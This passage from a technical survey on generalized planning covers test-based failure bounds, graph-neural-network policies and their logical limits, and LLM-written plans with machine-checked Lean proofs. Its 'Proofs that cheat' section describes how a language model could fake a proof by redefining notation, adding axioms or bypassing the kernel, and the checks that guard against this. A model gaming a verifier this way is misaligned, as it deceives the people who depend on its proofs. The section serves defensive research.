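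Longer plans explain only part of such a decline. The shortest plans averaged about 10 steps for five blocks and 69 for 25. If the policy learned from 1,103 examples had the same chance of error at every step, regardless of problem size, its 96.8 per cent success rate at five blocks would correspond to about 80 per cent at 25. It solved 38.4 per cent, so it must also have met situations in the larger problems that it handled worse.

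The last policy also solved its test problems with 200 blocks. Martín and Geffner tested it on 500 problems with 25 blocks, which puts an upper bound of about 0.6 per cent on its failure rate at that size. They did not prove the policy correct.

No sample of small instances can bound the failure rate on larger ones without a further assumption. Let D be the distribution of the tests and D′ the distribution of the instances that matter. A policy's failure rates under D and D′ can differ by as much as the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of instances. If D contains only small instances and D′ only large ones, that difference is 1, so a policy that passes every test under D can still fail on every instance from D′. For example, with two grippers, the full-load Gripper policy solves every instance with one or two balls but fails on every instance with three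 or more. A million tests on the one- and two-ball instances would bound its failure rate on them at 0.0003 per cent.

Sampling from all sizes doesn't remove the problem. The probabilities must add up to 1, so above some size all the instances together have a probability of, say, 1 per cent, and a policy can fail on all of them with little effect on its score.

A guarantee across sizes therefore needs an assumption about the domain or the learner. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) prove such a guarantee for a related task, checking plans that are longer and involve more objects than those in training. Whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, can learn to do this depends on the action schemas. In a *well-formed* domain, every effect of an action changes the value of some atom. The four-schema Blocksworld is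 an example, since a block is never picked up while the gripper already holds it. One can therefore tell whether the gripper holds block x by counting how often the plan has picked x up and subtracting how often it has put x down. This count works for plans of any length, and transformers can learn it in a form that carries over to longer plans.

In other domains an action may add an atom that is already true. If a plan can put a red ball into a bag that already contains one, and a single action removes all red balls, counting no longer works. Checking the plan then requires finding the last action that affected the atom, and Sarrof and colleagues show that for some such domains transformers should not be expected to generalise to longer plans. Their positive theorem assumes idealised training in which plan lengths and numbers of objects keep growing, so it gives no bound for a given sample.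 It also applies to checking a plan, which is easier than choosing the actions.

### Rare failures and dead ends

A failure rate counts all failures equally, but their consequences depend on the domain. If a Blocksworld policy gets stuck, a planner can take over from the current state, and the failure only adds computing time. No planner can reach the goal once a Spanner policy has moved the agent past a spanner it needs. At a failure rate of 2.5 per cent, the probability of at least one such failure first exceeds 50 per cent at 28 independent instances.

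Counting only dead ends in the tests doesn't give a better bound, because a dead-end rate of 2.5 per cent is still consistent with 120 runs that reach none. The rate is also an average over D. The policy may fail on every instance of one kind, such as those with a spanner in an unusual place, and so fail every time for a user who has only those instances. A proof of safety would cover those instances too.

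A low failure rate may be the best available result in a domain like Sokoban. A statistical bound is useful there if the instances come from a stable source and failures can be repaired.

### Instances that a plan should not solve

Tests normally contain only instances that the plan should solve. *Generalized Planning with Positive and Negative Examples* (Segovia-Aguas, Jiménez and Jonsson, 2020) adds *negative examples*, which are solvable instances that the general plan must fail to solve.

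In the main example, a robot has to paint every odd cell of a corridor black. Three candidate plans use the same block of actions: paint the current cell, step right, step right. The first plan performs the block exactly once, the second any number of times including zero, and the third at least once. All three solve a corridor of two cells, but the first fails on a corridor of six. A negative example with a single cell that needs no paint rules out the second plan, which solves it by doing nothing. The third plan paints the cell and fails, as intended.

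Negative examples test whether a plan does what its author meant, and they can expose a badly specified class. They do not test correctness on the class, because a plan that solves every instance in the class is still correct if it also solves instances outside it. Checking a negative example requires proof that the plan fails, which is harder than watching it succeed because the plan might run for ever. Segovia-Aguas and colleagues detect loops by saving a copy of the program's state and comparing later states with it, since a deterministic program that returns to an earlier state will repeat itself endlessly.

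With both positive and negative examples, a plan can be evaluated using standard machine learning measures. *Recall* is the share of positive examples that the plan solves, *precision* is the share of solved examples that are positive, and *accuracy* is the share of all examples with the right outcome. In five of six tasks, at least one of the two methods that learned from negative examples had higher accuracy than learning from positive examples alone, but always by less than four percentage points.

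Accuracy can be misleading here. On the task of visiting every element of a linked list, programs learned from positive examples alone had 81.9 per cent accuracy but only 8.1 per cent recall. The reported figures imply that about 19 per cent of the test examples were positive, so a program that solved nothing would have scored about 81 per cent.

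## Neural network policies and the limits of what they can represent

Symbolic learners choose from a pool of features that grows exponentially with the complexity limit, and some domains seem to need very complex features. In *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022) mention an earlier program that could not learn a general value function for Logistics or Blocksworld, apparently because these require features of complexity 22 and 49, far above the usual limit of 8. A neural network avoids the pool by learning its own features from the training states, but its policy is no longer a short list of rules that someone can read and prove correct.

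### From a state to a number

A *value function* V assigns a number to every state, and the *greedy* policy always moves to the successor with the lowest number. Q_clear is the class of problems whose goal is to clear a target block. If the goal also requires the gripper to be empty, V = 2n + H is exactly the number of steps left, where n is the number of blocks above the target and H is 1 if the gripper holds a block and 0 otherwise. For example, if c is on b, b is on the target a, d is on the table, and the gripper is empty, V is 4. Unstack(c, b) lowers V to 3 and Pickup(d) raises it to 5, so the greedy policy unstacks c.

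The network in the 2022 paper, a *relational graph neural network*, computes V for a state with any number of objects:

1. Every object starts with a list of 64 numbers, called its *embedding*. The input also includes goal atoms such as clear_g(a).
2. For each true atom, a small neural network takes the embeddings of the atom's objects and produces one message for each object. Every predicate has its own small network.
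3. The program aggregates each object's messages by taking roughly the largest value in each position. Another small network uses the result to update the object's embedding.
4. After 30 rounds of steps 2 and 3, called *layers*, the *readout* passes each embedding through a small network, adds up the results and turns the sum into V with one last network.

The weights depend only on the predicates, so a network trained on five blocks also accepts five hundred.

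Suitable weights could compute 2n + H as follows. In the first layer, the atom clear_g(a) marks a as the target. In the second layer, on(b, a) passes the mark up to b, and in the third, on(c, b) passes it up to c. The readout counts the marked blocks other than the target, doubles the count, and adds 1 if there is a "holding" atom. Training has to find weights with a similar effect.

### When a loss of zero would be a proof

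Training adjusts the weights to reduce a *loss*, a measure of error. For a non-goal state s with successors s′, the main part of the 2022 loss is

max{0, 1 + min V(s′) − V(s)}.

This term is zero exactly when V(s) exceeds the value of the best successor by at least one. Two further terms keep V(s) between V*(s) and 2V*(s), where V*(s) is the length of the shortest plan. At goal states, the loss is |V(s)|.

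If the loss were zero on every state of every instance in a class Q without dead ends, every greedy step would lower V by at least 1. V could never be negative, so a run from s₀ would take at most V(s₀) steps. The run could end only at a goal, because every other state would have a successor with a lower value. The policy would therefore be closed, safe and acyclic on all of Q. V would play the same role as the decreasing measures in hand proofs of symbolic policies.

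A run that always moves to the best successor must end if the main term of the loss is below 1 at every state, even if the loss isn't zero. Each move then lowers V, and an instance has finitely many states. But the loss reported in training is an average. An average of 0.01 over 40,000 states is consistent with a loss of 1 at 400 of them, and any of these could be part of a loop.

Ståhlberg and colleagues computed the loss only on states from small instances. Their Blocksworld training instances had four to seven blocks, and their test instances had nine to seventeen. So a low loss is, at best, evidence that the policy solves the instances it was trained on. Gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps, doesn't guarantee that the policy solves even those.

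Domains with dead ends need an extra condition, because the greedy choice must never lead into one. In the main experiments, the researchers avoided the issue by changing Spanner so that the man can walk back for spanners he has missed.

Reinforcement learning often uses a stricter loss, |V(s) − (1 + min V(s′))|, which is zero everywhere only if V equals V*. A network that achieved this would produce shortest plans, but finding those is NP-hard in Blocksworld, so a network of this kind is very unlikely to compute V* for the whole class. Simple general policies do exist if plans can be longer than necessary. Consistent with this, the Blocksworld policy solved none of its 20 test instances when trained with the stricter loss and all of them when trained with the inequality.

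### Loops and the list of visited states

The 2022 tests ran two versions of each policy. The plain version always moves to the successor with the lowest value. The version with *cycle avoidance* records the states it has visited and moves to the lowest-value unvisited successor.

| Domain | Test instances | Solved by the plain policy | Solved with cycle avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 20 | 20 | 20 |
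| Delivery | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Gripper | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Miconic | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Visitall | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| Spanner (two-way path) | 41 | 24 | 30 |
| Reward | 15 | 3 | 11 |
| Logistics | 28 | 0 | 17 |
| Total | 269 | 209 | 243 |

These domains have no dead ends, so the plain policy always has a next step. Each of its 60 failures was therefore either a loop or a run still unfinished after 1,000 steps.

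Cycle avoidance makes any policy acyclic, even one with random values, because no run can repeat a state. The policy can still be incorrect, because a run can get stuck once it has visited every successor of its current state, so the policy may no longer be closed. The next step also depends on the whole history of the run, which makes the method more like a search than a policy that uses only the current state.

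Plan lengths indicate how much the network depends on the list of visited states. On 35 Miconic instances for which an optimal planner found shortest plans, the network's plans had 1,170 steps in total, against a minimum of 1,164, so its values must have been reliable almost everywhere. In Logistics, coverage rose from 0 to 60 per cent with cycle avoidance, but on 15 comparable instances the plans had 3,665 steps against a minimum of 377, so the list probably accounts for much of the success there.

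### Two variables and thirty layers

The Logistics failure has a logical cause. Message passing is related to the *Weisfeiler-Leman test*, a procedure for telling graphs apart. The test starts by giving every vertex the same colour. In each round, every vertex takes a new colour that depends on its old one and on how many neighbours it has of each colour. If two graphs end up with different numbers of some colour, their structures differ, but graphs with different structures can also end up with the same colours. For example, the test can't distinguish a ring of six vertices from two separate rings of three, since every vertex in both graphs always has two neighbours of its own colour. A standard graph network can't distinguish them either, because it updates each vertex from the same information as the test does.

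Cai, Fürer and Immerman proved that two graphs get the same colours exactly when they satisfy the same formulas of C2. This is first-order logic with only two variable names and with quantifiers such as "there are at least five". A formula may reuse its variables. If E(x, y) means that a road leads from x to y, and T marks the targets, then

∃y (E(x, y) ∧ ∃x (E(y, x) ∧ T(x)))

says that x is two steps from a target. The inner x is a new location, and the formula no longer has a name for the original one.

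Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2021), in *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks*, used this connection to predict which domains a network could handle. They trained networks directly on V*, mostly for goals with a single atom, where shortest plans are easy to compute. The plain greedy policies solved all 306 test instances, 300 of them with shortest plans. The six instances without shortest plans were all in Rovers. Each vehicle there has its own map, so "rover r can drive from x to y" relates three objects, and a formula for r's distance to a target needs three variables.

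To test this explanation, they designed a smaller domain in which robot vacuum cleaners must clean one spot. When all robots shared a map, the network solved 20 of 20 problems optimally. When each robot had its own map, it solved one. It still solved only four with separate maps and at most five robots, so the separate maps caused more of the difficulty than the number of robots did.

A Logistics policy has to compare the city a package is in with the city it must reach. If the package is in a truck, one chain of relations leads from the package to the truck, then to the truck's location and that location's city. Another leads from the package to its goal location and then to that location's city. To check that both chains end in the same city, a formula needs one variable to keep referring to the first city while it follows the other chain, so two variables aren't enough. In the network,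 the messages that reach the package can encode that each chain ends in some city, but not which one if the cities otherwise look alike.

Reward and Spanner fail for a different reason. C2 can express distances, but each additional step requires a longer formula and more network layers to evaluate it. According to Ståhlberg and colleagues, a network can't compute shortest paths longer than its number of layers. If the nearest reward is more than 30 cells away, the values don't reliably indicate which way to move.

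### Adding the missing relations

One fix is to add *derived atoms*, which state relations that follow from existing ones. In the 2022 paper, Ståhlberg and colleagues added four compositions of relations to Logistics, such as one that gives the city of a package inside a truck. With these atoms and cycle avoidance, the network solved all 28 instances instead of 17. Without cycle avoidance, it still solved only four, so adding the atoms had not made the policy acyclic.

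In Spanner, adding the transitive closure of the "link" relation connects each location to all later ones on the path. The distance to the gate is then the number of locations linked to the current one, which a single layer can count. On 36 smaller instances, a ten-layer network without the extra atoms solved eight with the plain policy, while a two-layer network with them solved all 36. However, the closure enlarges the input, adding up to 10,000 atoms for 100 locations, and someone has to know which relations are missing.

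*Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2024) changes the network's input so that the network can compose relations itself. The network keeps an embedding for each pair of objects. If one atom connects o with o′ and another connects o′ with o″, an extra atom lets the pairs (o, o′), (o′, o″) and (o, o″) exchange messages. This captures many three-variable features without an embedding for every triple, so 50 objects need 2,500 embeddings instead of 125,000.

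The new network did much better in domains that need three variables, but worse in Gripper, which doesn't. All these tests used cycle avoidance:

| Domain | Embeddings for objects | Embeddings for pairs, with compositions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Visitall with x and y coordinates | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Grid | 9 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Rovers | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Gripper | 18 of 18 | 11 of 18 |

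Both networks solved all 20 problems in the vacuum-cleaner domain, but the original took 4,317 steps in total and the new one took 192. This is one of the largest improvements, though coverage does not reflect it. Ståhlberg and colleagues conclude that the original network reached the goal by accident.

A separate test used strictly greedy policies without cycle avoidance. A robot had to cross a grid with blocked cells, and each cell was described only by its two coordinates. The original network solved about 60 per cent of the instances, pair embeddings alone raised this to 81 per cent, and adding compositions raised it to 100 per cent.

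### Two towers that look the same

The networks may be weaker than C2 suggests. In *Relational GNNs Cannot Learn C2 Features for Planning*, Chen (2025) gives an example with two objects, a and b, and the goal q(a, b) and q(b, a). In one state the goal atoms are true, and in another the true atoms are q(a, a) and q(b, b). In both states, each object appears once as the first argument and once as the second. If a and b start with equal embeddings, they receive the same messages in both states, so the network returns the same value for the goal state and for the other state, which is two steps from the goal.

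The C2 formula ∃x∃y (q_g(x, y) ∧ ¬q(x, y)), which is true when some goal atom is not yet true, can separate these states. The network fails to separate them because q(x, y) and q_g(x, y) produce separate messages, and no step compares the two atoms. The theorem about C2 concerns graph networks whose graph contains the relevant relations as edges, so it does not automatically apply to this network.

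Chen also compared the network's outputs for the two states across 100,000 random choices of weights, and they always differed by less than one per cent. When Chen trained the network on just these states, with target values of 2 and 0, the average error never fell below 1, the lowest possible for a network that gives both states the same value. Chen calls these experiments "not entirely conclusive" because of rounding errors.

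The same problem can arise in Blocksworld. Suppose the goal is a on b and c on d, with b and d on the table. In the goal state, a and c are each on top of a block and need to be on top of one, while b and d are each under a block and need to be under one. The same is true when a is on d and c is on b, which is six steps from the goal. If the blocks have equal starting embeddings, the network gives both states the same value. If that value is lower than all others, as it should be for a goal, a greedy policy that starts in the second state repeatedly lifts one block and puts it back where it was. Cycle avoidance would hide this fault by preventing the policy from returning to the earlier state.

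This is consistent with the perfect Blocksworld score, because the goal in the competition instances is a single tower, in which every block has a different place. The networks of 2021 and 2022 also fill half of each starting embedding with random numbers, which could distinguish the objects in Chen's example. Later versions set every object's starting embedding to zeros.

Chen recommends encoding the state as a graph in which the edge between two objects is labelled with every relation that holds between them, including the goal relations. The labels then show whether a goal atom is also true in the state. Pair embeddings also distinguish the two Blocksworld states, because the pair (a, b) receives messages from both on(a, b) and on_g(a, b) only if both atoms are present.

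### When a policy is possible but training misses it

A network may be able to represent a good policy and still not learn it. This probably happened to the pair network in Gripper, where its performance declined even though the less expressive original network solved every instance. Ståhlberg and colleagues suspect that the larger number of messages slowed training until it ran out of time. Edge Transformers, also in the comparison, can in theory distinguish everything that three-variable logic can, yet they solved none of the 20 Logistics instances.

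*Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2025) gives a clearer example. Its network outputs a probability for each successor state and an estimate of each state's value. Training uses the value estimates to judge moves, and raises the probability of those that turn out better than expected. With cycle avoidance, the best version solved 193 of 220 test instances.

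In Spanner with dead ends, this version solved 15 of 22 instances. It failed when there were more spanners or nuts than in training. C2 features are enough to recognise the dead ends, so the limits of the logic don't explain the failure. When the researchers replaced the learned value estimates with exact ones during training, the resulting policy solved all 22 instances. They concluded that ordinary training had probably sampled too few dead ends.

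Logistics had both kinds of problem. An extra atom recording whether a package is in the right city gave the network information it couldn't compute, and raised coverage from 36 to 91 per cent. Changing the training objective from finding short plans to reaching the goal without a loop then raised coverage to 100 per cent. The new objective removed the conflict between finding shortest plans, which is NP-hard in Logistics, and finding plans that generalise.

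These distinctions help in deciding what to fix. More training data won't help if the network must give the same output for two states that need different decisions. If the problem is training, a more expressive network may not help.

### Leaving the small steps to a search

A short search before each decision can reduce what the network has to represent. In *Iterated Width* search, the program searches outwards from the current state and discards any state that makes no atom true for the first time in that search. The policy then chooses one of the remaining states and jumps to it, however many actions away it is. In Delivery, picking up and delivering n packages takes 2n jumps on a grid of any size. The network no longer has to compute the distance to a package, because the search finds the path.

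Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies*, made this practical for very large instances. Their network evaluates all possible jumps at once and represents each by how it changes the current state, which reduced training memory from over 24 gigabytes to at most four. They also made the search coarser by ignoring all but one object in each atom when checking whether the atom is new. The number of states to consider then grows with the number of objects instead of the number of atoms. However, the search loses the original method's guarantee of finding the goal in certain easy problems. The input also marks each goal atom as true or false, which avoids the problem in Chen's example.

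The policies solved 668 of the 900 instances in a 2023 planning competition, compared with 586 for the classical planner LAMA and 519 for a policy that chose single actions. The Blocksworld policy, trained on at most 20 blocks, solved all 90 of its instances, the largest of which had 488 blocks. In Satellite, which needs more than C2, the policy solved 88 of 90 instances. In separate tests, the method solved every Logistics and Grid instance.

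The policies did badly on two puzzle domains. They solved 13 of 90 Sokoban instances, while LAMA solved 44, and none in Floortile, where LAMA solved 15. Aichmüller and colleagues attribute the Floortile result to training, because failed attempts in that domain rarely contain anything useful to learn from.

The tests still excluded visited states. The researchers also tested five versions of each policy and reported the best result, so the coverage is a somewhat optimistic estimate for new instances.

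### Checking a trained network

A program can check a policy on one small instance by running it from every reachable state. This soon becomes impossible as instances grow, and checking the policy then requires reasoning about many states at once.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes checks of single decisions from checks of whole runs. Single-decision checks test whether any input in a given region makes the network choose a bad action, for instance whether sensor noise could make a robot facing an obstacle drive forward. This problem is NP-hard for common networks, though approximate methods can handle many practical cases. But a policy can pass every such check and still fail over a long run. For example, a planning policy can loop even though each of its moves looks harmless. Checking whole runs requires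 a model of the environment as well as the network, and is much harder to scale.

Vinzent, Hoffmann and colleagues developed a whole-run method for planning based on *predicate abstraction*, which groups states by which of a chosen set of conditions they satisfy. For each pair of groups, a solver checks whether the network could choose an action that leads from a state in the first group to a state in the second. If no chain of such steps connects the starting groups to an unsafe one, the policy is safe from every starting state they contain. A chain that reaches an unsafe group may combine steps that cannot all occur in one run, in which case the method needs finer conditions. Proving that the policy is safe does not prove that it reaches the goal.

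These verification methods analyse a network with a fixed number of inputs. A relational network performs a different computation for every number of objects, because each extra object adds embeddings and messages. One can write out the computation for ten objects as an ordinary network and try to verify it, but the result does not guarantee anything about eleven. The tools that Marzari and colleagues compare cover several network types, but not graph networks.

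The network that computes 2n + H by marking blocks shows how a policy can be correct up to some size and then fail. With 30 layers, the network can mark the target and at most 29 blocks above it. The greedy policy is therefore correct for every tower with up to 29 blocks above the target. When there are 30 blocks above the target, the policy lifts the top one. The network then computes the same value, 58, for putting that block aside and for putting it back, because it counts 29 blocks either way. If the policy breaks the tie by putting the block back, it repeats these two moves forever. Verifying every instance with up to 29 blocks above the target would not reveal the fault.

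Testing finitely many instances can prove correctness for an infinite class only if a theorem extends the result from the tested sizes to all the others, as Hu and Levesque's does for problems that vary in a single number. These experiments with relational networks include no such theorem and no proof that a trained policy solves its whole class. A perfect test score doesn't prove this either, because it can at best put an upper bound on the policy's failure rate.

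A proof might start from what the network has learned. In the 2021 paper, Ståhlberg and colleagues tested whether a linear formula could recover hand-written features from the network's internal numbers. For the goal of putting x on y, the formula recovered the number of blocks above x plus the number above y much better than it recovered either count separately. The value function needs that sum, so the network had apparently learned a sensible feature. But the match was approximate, and a proof would need it to be exact, or at least close enough, in every state.

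A program can also check the policy while it runs. Before each step, the program can compare the best successor's value with the current state's value, and hand over to a planner if the successor's value isn't lower. A run that passes every check can't loop. This is not enough in a domain with dead ends, because the values may keep falling on the way into one.

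## Plans written by language models and checked by proof assistants

A large language model can write a general plan as an ordinary computer program, which people can read and reason about, unlike the weights of a policy network. The program works directly with objects and atoms, so it needs no sound abstraction. A proof only has to show that the list of actions the program returns is always a plan.

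### Programs tested on examples

Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to write such programs for seven domains. They gave the model the PDDL domain and two example instances. It first summarised the domain in words, then proposed a strategy, then wrote a Python function that turns an instance's objects, initial state and goal into a list of actions. They had to ask for a strategy "without using search" because GPT-4 otherwise often proposed an ordinary planner.

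A script ran the function on up to ten training instances and reported failures to GPT-4, which had four chances to repair the code. The script checked plans with VAL, a validator that simulates a plan action by action. Averaged over ten runs, the programs solved every test instance of a hiking domain and 80 to 90 per cent of those in Delivery, Gripper and Ferry, but only 10 per cent in Spanner and 1 per cent in Miconic. Without the repairs, the share of instances solved in Delivery fell from 90 to 10 per cent.

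In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025) debug the strategy before generating any code, because a program that correctly implements a wrong strategy is still wrong. The model writes the strategy as pseudocode and follows it itself to produce plans for six small instances, which VAL then checks. If a plan fails, the model must identify the faulty step in the pseudocode before making changes. In one Logistics example, the strategy never unloaded the package from the truck at the airport, so the package could not be loaded onto the aeroplane. Once the strategy passes or the attempts run out, the model writes up to five programs and debugs each one up to three times.

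With DeepSeek-V3.2, the best of three runs solved every test instance in 14 of 17 domains, all except Rovers, Minigrid and Beluga. Results varied a lot between runs. For example, with GPT-4o, one run produced a perfect program for Spanner, while the programs from the other two solved no instances.

Stein and colleagues then read the perfect programs and argued that each one solves every instance its domain's generator can produce. Most of the programs loop over the goal atoms and achieve them one at a time, so if the loop body handles every case correctly, a larger instance only requires more iterations.

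Reading the programs also showed where they fail. The Ferry programs fail if a car is already on the ferry at the start. The Miconic programs use a floor's name, such as f1-b0, to determine which building it belongs to, so renaming the floors makes them fail even though it does not change the problem. Tests on instances from the usual generator would not reveal this dependence on names, because the generator always uses the same naming scheme.

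Later work improved the programs but relied on the same kind of evidence. *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to repeatedly combine and modify programs to obtain shorter plans. It scores each program by its average plan length on the training instances, with a large penalty for every instance the program fails to solve. This score does not establish that a program is correct for every instance in the class.

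### A program and a theorem about it

In September 2026, *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* replaced manual review with a machine-checked proof. Stein and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol write both the general plan and its correctness proof in Lean. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so a theorem can refer to the same function that a computer runs.

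Lean turns every proof into a formal expression, which a small program called the *kernel* checks. People and language models usually write proofs with *tactics*, commands that build this expression. The Lean language reference notes that a bug in a tactic cannot make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces.

The method starts with a converter, an ordinary program that involves no language model. It translates the PDDL domain into Lean definitions:

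- each object becomes a whole number;
- each predicate becomes a function that returns true or false for given objects;
- each action schema becomes two functions, one that states its preconditions and one that computes the next state;
- the goal assigns "true", "false" or "no requirement" to every atom that actions can change.

Since objects are now numbers, the general plan can no longer read a floor's building from its name.

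The language model then writes a function called *solve*, which takes a state s and a goal g and returns a list of ground actions. Lean has to accept the code, and VAL has to accept the plans that it returns for six small instances. The theorem to prove is

for all s and g: if ValidInit(s) and ValidGoal(s, g), then ValidPlan(π, s) and SatisfiesGoal(runPlan(π, s), g), where π = solve(s, g).

ValidInit and ValidGoal define the class of instances. ValidPlan(π, s) means that each action's preconditions hold when it is applied, and runPlan(π, s) is the state after the last action. The theorem must conclude both that the plan is valid and that the final state satisfies the goal, because runPlan applies effects without checking preconditions. If the theorem required only that the final state satisfy the goal, it would hold for a program that applies the tighten action to every nut in Spanner from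 the shed, without a spanner.

The theorem holds "for all s and g", so it covers infinitely many instances, of every size. But it doesn't limit how long *solve* may run or how many actions *solve* may return, so even an exhaustive search could satisfy the theorem. The programs are fast because of the strategies they implement.

### How the proof goes in Spanner

The paper prints the function for Spanner. At each location, the man picks up every usable spanner and then walks to the next linked location. When there is no next location, he tightens each loose nut with a usable spanner he is carrying.

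Lean must establish that a function terminates on every input before the function can be used in proofs like this one. The function for Spanner therefore has a counter that starts at the number of objects and falls by one with each step along the path. Termination follows from the way the function is written, whereas the Sieve and similar tests establish it by analysing a policy's rules. The proof must still show that the counter is large enough, which holds because a path without cycles visits each location at most once.

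If the man has no usable spanner left, the function skips the nut and returns a plan that misses the goal. A proof has to show that this never happens on a valid instance. When the man reaches the gate, he has collected every spanner, so he carries at least as many usable spanners as there are loose nuts. Each tightening lowers both numbers by one, so he always has a usable spanner for the next loose nut. Proving that he has collected every spanner needs an induction along the path, and it relies on the conditions in ValidInit that exclude forks and misplaced spanners.

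### Invariants that the machine checks

Arguments like this use *invariants*, facts that hold in every state a run passes through, such as "each nut is either tightened or loose". A language model could derive these from the initial state and the action schemas, but Stein and colleagues write them in advance and include them in the definition of a valid state. The model then has to prove that applying any action schema in a valid state leads to another valid state.

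This is stricter than the 2022 system that tested abstractions with the solver Z3. That system accepted its user's state constraints without checking them, whereas here the proof about an action would fail if that action could break an invariant. An invariant can still exclude initial states that somebody cares about.

One of the paper's remarks shows how easily a formal condition can differ from what its author intended. According to the paper, the invariant about nuts makes it unnecessary to state separately that no nut is tightened at the start. But the printed formula uses an inclusive "or" between "tightened" and "loose", so it allows a nut to be both at once. This mistake is harmless because it makes the class slightly larger and the theorem slightly stronger. A mistake that made the class smaller would weaken the theorem, and Lean would not warn about it.

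### Twelve domains out of thirteen

In the basic version of the method, the model writes the whole proof at once and may revise it up to six times in response to Lean's error messages. It also receives simple lemmas about what each action changes and leaves unchanged, for example that walking never changes what the man is carrying. A program derives these lemmas from the PDDL file.

This worked for seven of the 13 domains. For the other six, the model replied that the proof was too complex to write in one go. Stein and colleagues then let it begin with a sketch that lists the lemmas it needs and leaves some of them unproved. A script adds the pieces to the file one by one. When Lean rejects a piece, the model repairs it and keeps everything that Lean has already accepted. The process gives up if the same piece fails six times in a row. This produced proofs for five more domains:

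| Domain | Version | Exchanges with the model for the proof | Definitions and lemmas it wrote for the proof | Minutes for plan and proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | basic | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Ferry | basic | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Hiking | basic | 2 | 16 | 12 |
| Delivery | basic | 3 | 15 | 13 |
| Grippers | basic | 3 | 23 | 13 |
| Logistics | basic | 3 | 46 | 20 |
| Satellite | basic | 4 | 17 | 27 |
| Miconic | iterative | 11 | 27 | 25 |
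| Blocksworld | iterative | 24 | 42 | 30 |
| Goldminer | iterative | 36 | 71 | 47 |
| Spanner | iterative | 36 | 46 | 49 |
| Rovers | iterative | 45 | 66 | 54 |

A simple plan can have a difficult proof. The strategy for Spanner fits in two sentences, but its proof took longer than any other except the one for Rovers. Whether the last nut gets tightened depends on what the man did at every earlier location. In Ferry, by contrast, the program repeats the same few steps for each car, so the proof can treat the cars separately.

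Rovers is the most surprising success, because the earlier Python programs never solved more than 60 per cent of its test instances. There was therefore no perfect program to analyse by hand, and the machine-checked proof came before any analysis by hand.

### What people supplied, and what a missing proof means

The pipeline is automatic only once it has its inputs. People wrote the invariants and the conditions that define each class (Stein and colleagues consider writing the conditions the user's job). People also checked the earlier paper's pseudocode, which was the starting point, and corrected it where necessary. The times in the table exclude this manual work.

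Stein and colleagues took 13 of the 17 domains from the earlier paper. They left out Gripper because it resembles Grippers, Beluga because language models struggle to find a general plan for it, and Minigrid and Visitall because it is not straightforward to specify which instances are solvable. The success rate of 12 out of 13 therefore applies to domains where people already had a good strategy and could specify the solvable instances.

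For Transport, the model wrote a program but never completed the proof. The program solved all the easy and medium test instances from a 2023 planning competition. It may well be correct, since the model's failure shows only that it did not find a proof within its limits. A valid, solvable instance on which the program fails would show that it is wrong, but nobody has reported one.

### Proofs that cheat

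A language model told to make Lean accept a file may do so without proving the theorem. Stein and colleagues identify three ways this could happen.

The model could change the theorem's meaning by adding an assumption or by redefining notation, which Lean allows. For example, redefining the symbol for "and" to mean "or" would make the theorem much easier to prove without changing its text. The model could also introduce an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and derive the theorem from it. Because Lean code can manipulate Lean itself, the model could even add a theorem to the list of proved results without the kernel checking it.

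There are four checks against these tricks:

- a script rejects any code that changes how Lean reads later code, such as new notation or macros;
- the final file must contain the theorem exactly as the researchers wrote it;
- the proof may depend only on Lean's standard axioms;
- the researchers rebuild the whole file from scratch and run a separate checker on it.

According to the Lean reference, a separate proof checker catches code that bypasses the kernel, but its verdict is meaningful only if the formal theorem means what people think it means and nobody has planted sophisticated malicious code in the imported libraries.

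The first of these conditions often fails in practice. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used collections of Lean theorems for testing language models. Its automatic checkers reported 4,833 possible defects, and a machine could confirm 398 of them. These included theorems with counterexamples and theorems that were true only because nothing satisfied their assumptions. All four safeguards could pass even if ValidInit contained a mistake of this kind, so somebody still has to read ValidInit carefully.

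### Compared with a proof through a sound abstraction

Both routes end in a statement about every instance of a class, but they rely on different assumptions. The 2022 system relied on Z3, a large and complicated solver, and on unproved state constraints. It covered only soundness, leaving termination and the choice of policy to other tools. The Lean theorem covers the whole claim, from the first action to the goal, and depends on a much smaller checker. The proof does not cover the converter, however. Stein and colleagues argue on paper that each translated action is applicable in the same states as the original and has the same result, but Lean has not checked that argument.

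A soundness proof is easier to reuse than a Lean proof because it holds for every policy over the same features and abstract actions. A planner can therefore search for a shorter or simpler policy without a new proof. A Lean proof covers only one program, and editing that program may break it. The lemmas about individual actions and the proofs of the invariants can still be reused, because they don't refer to *solve*.

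The Lean method can handle more domains because Lean's recursive definitions let a proof use "reachable from" or "somewhere above" directly, where the earlier systems had to approximate them. The proof still needs quantities that rise or fall, such as the numbers of spanners and nuts, but these can be any quantities that Lean can define, and nobody has to choose a small set of features in advance. However, the proofs took minutes where Z3 took seconds, and no theorem guarantees that the model will find a proof when one exists. If models become better at proving theorems, the method should work in more domains without any new planning theory.

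### Proving a heuristic instead of a plan

A general plan may return plans that are longer than necessary. Finding a shortest plan usually takes search, which most planners guide with a *heuristic*, a function h that estimates the number of steps left. The search algorithm A* returns a shortest plan if its heuristic is *admissible*, meaning that h never overestimates. Testing cannot establish admissibility, because it has to hold in every state of every instance.

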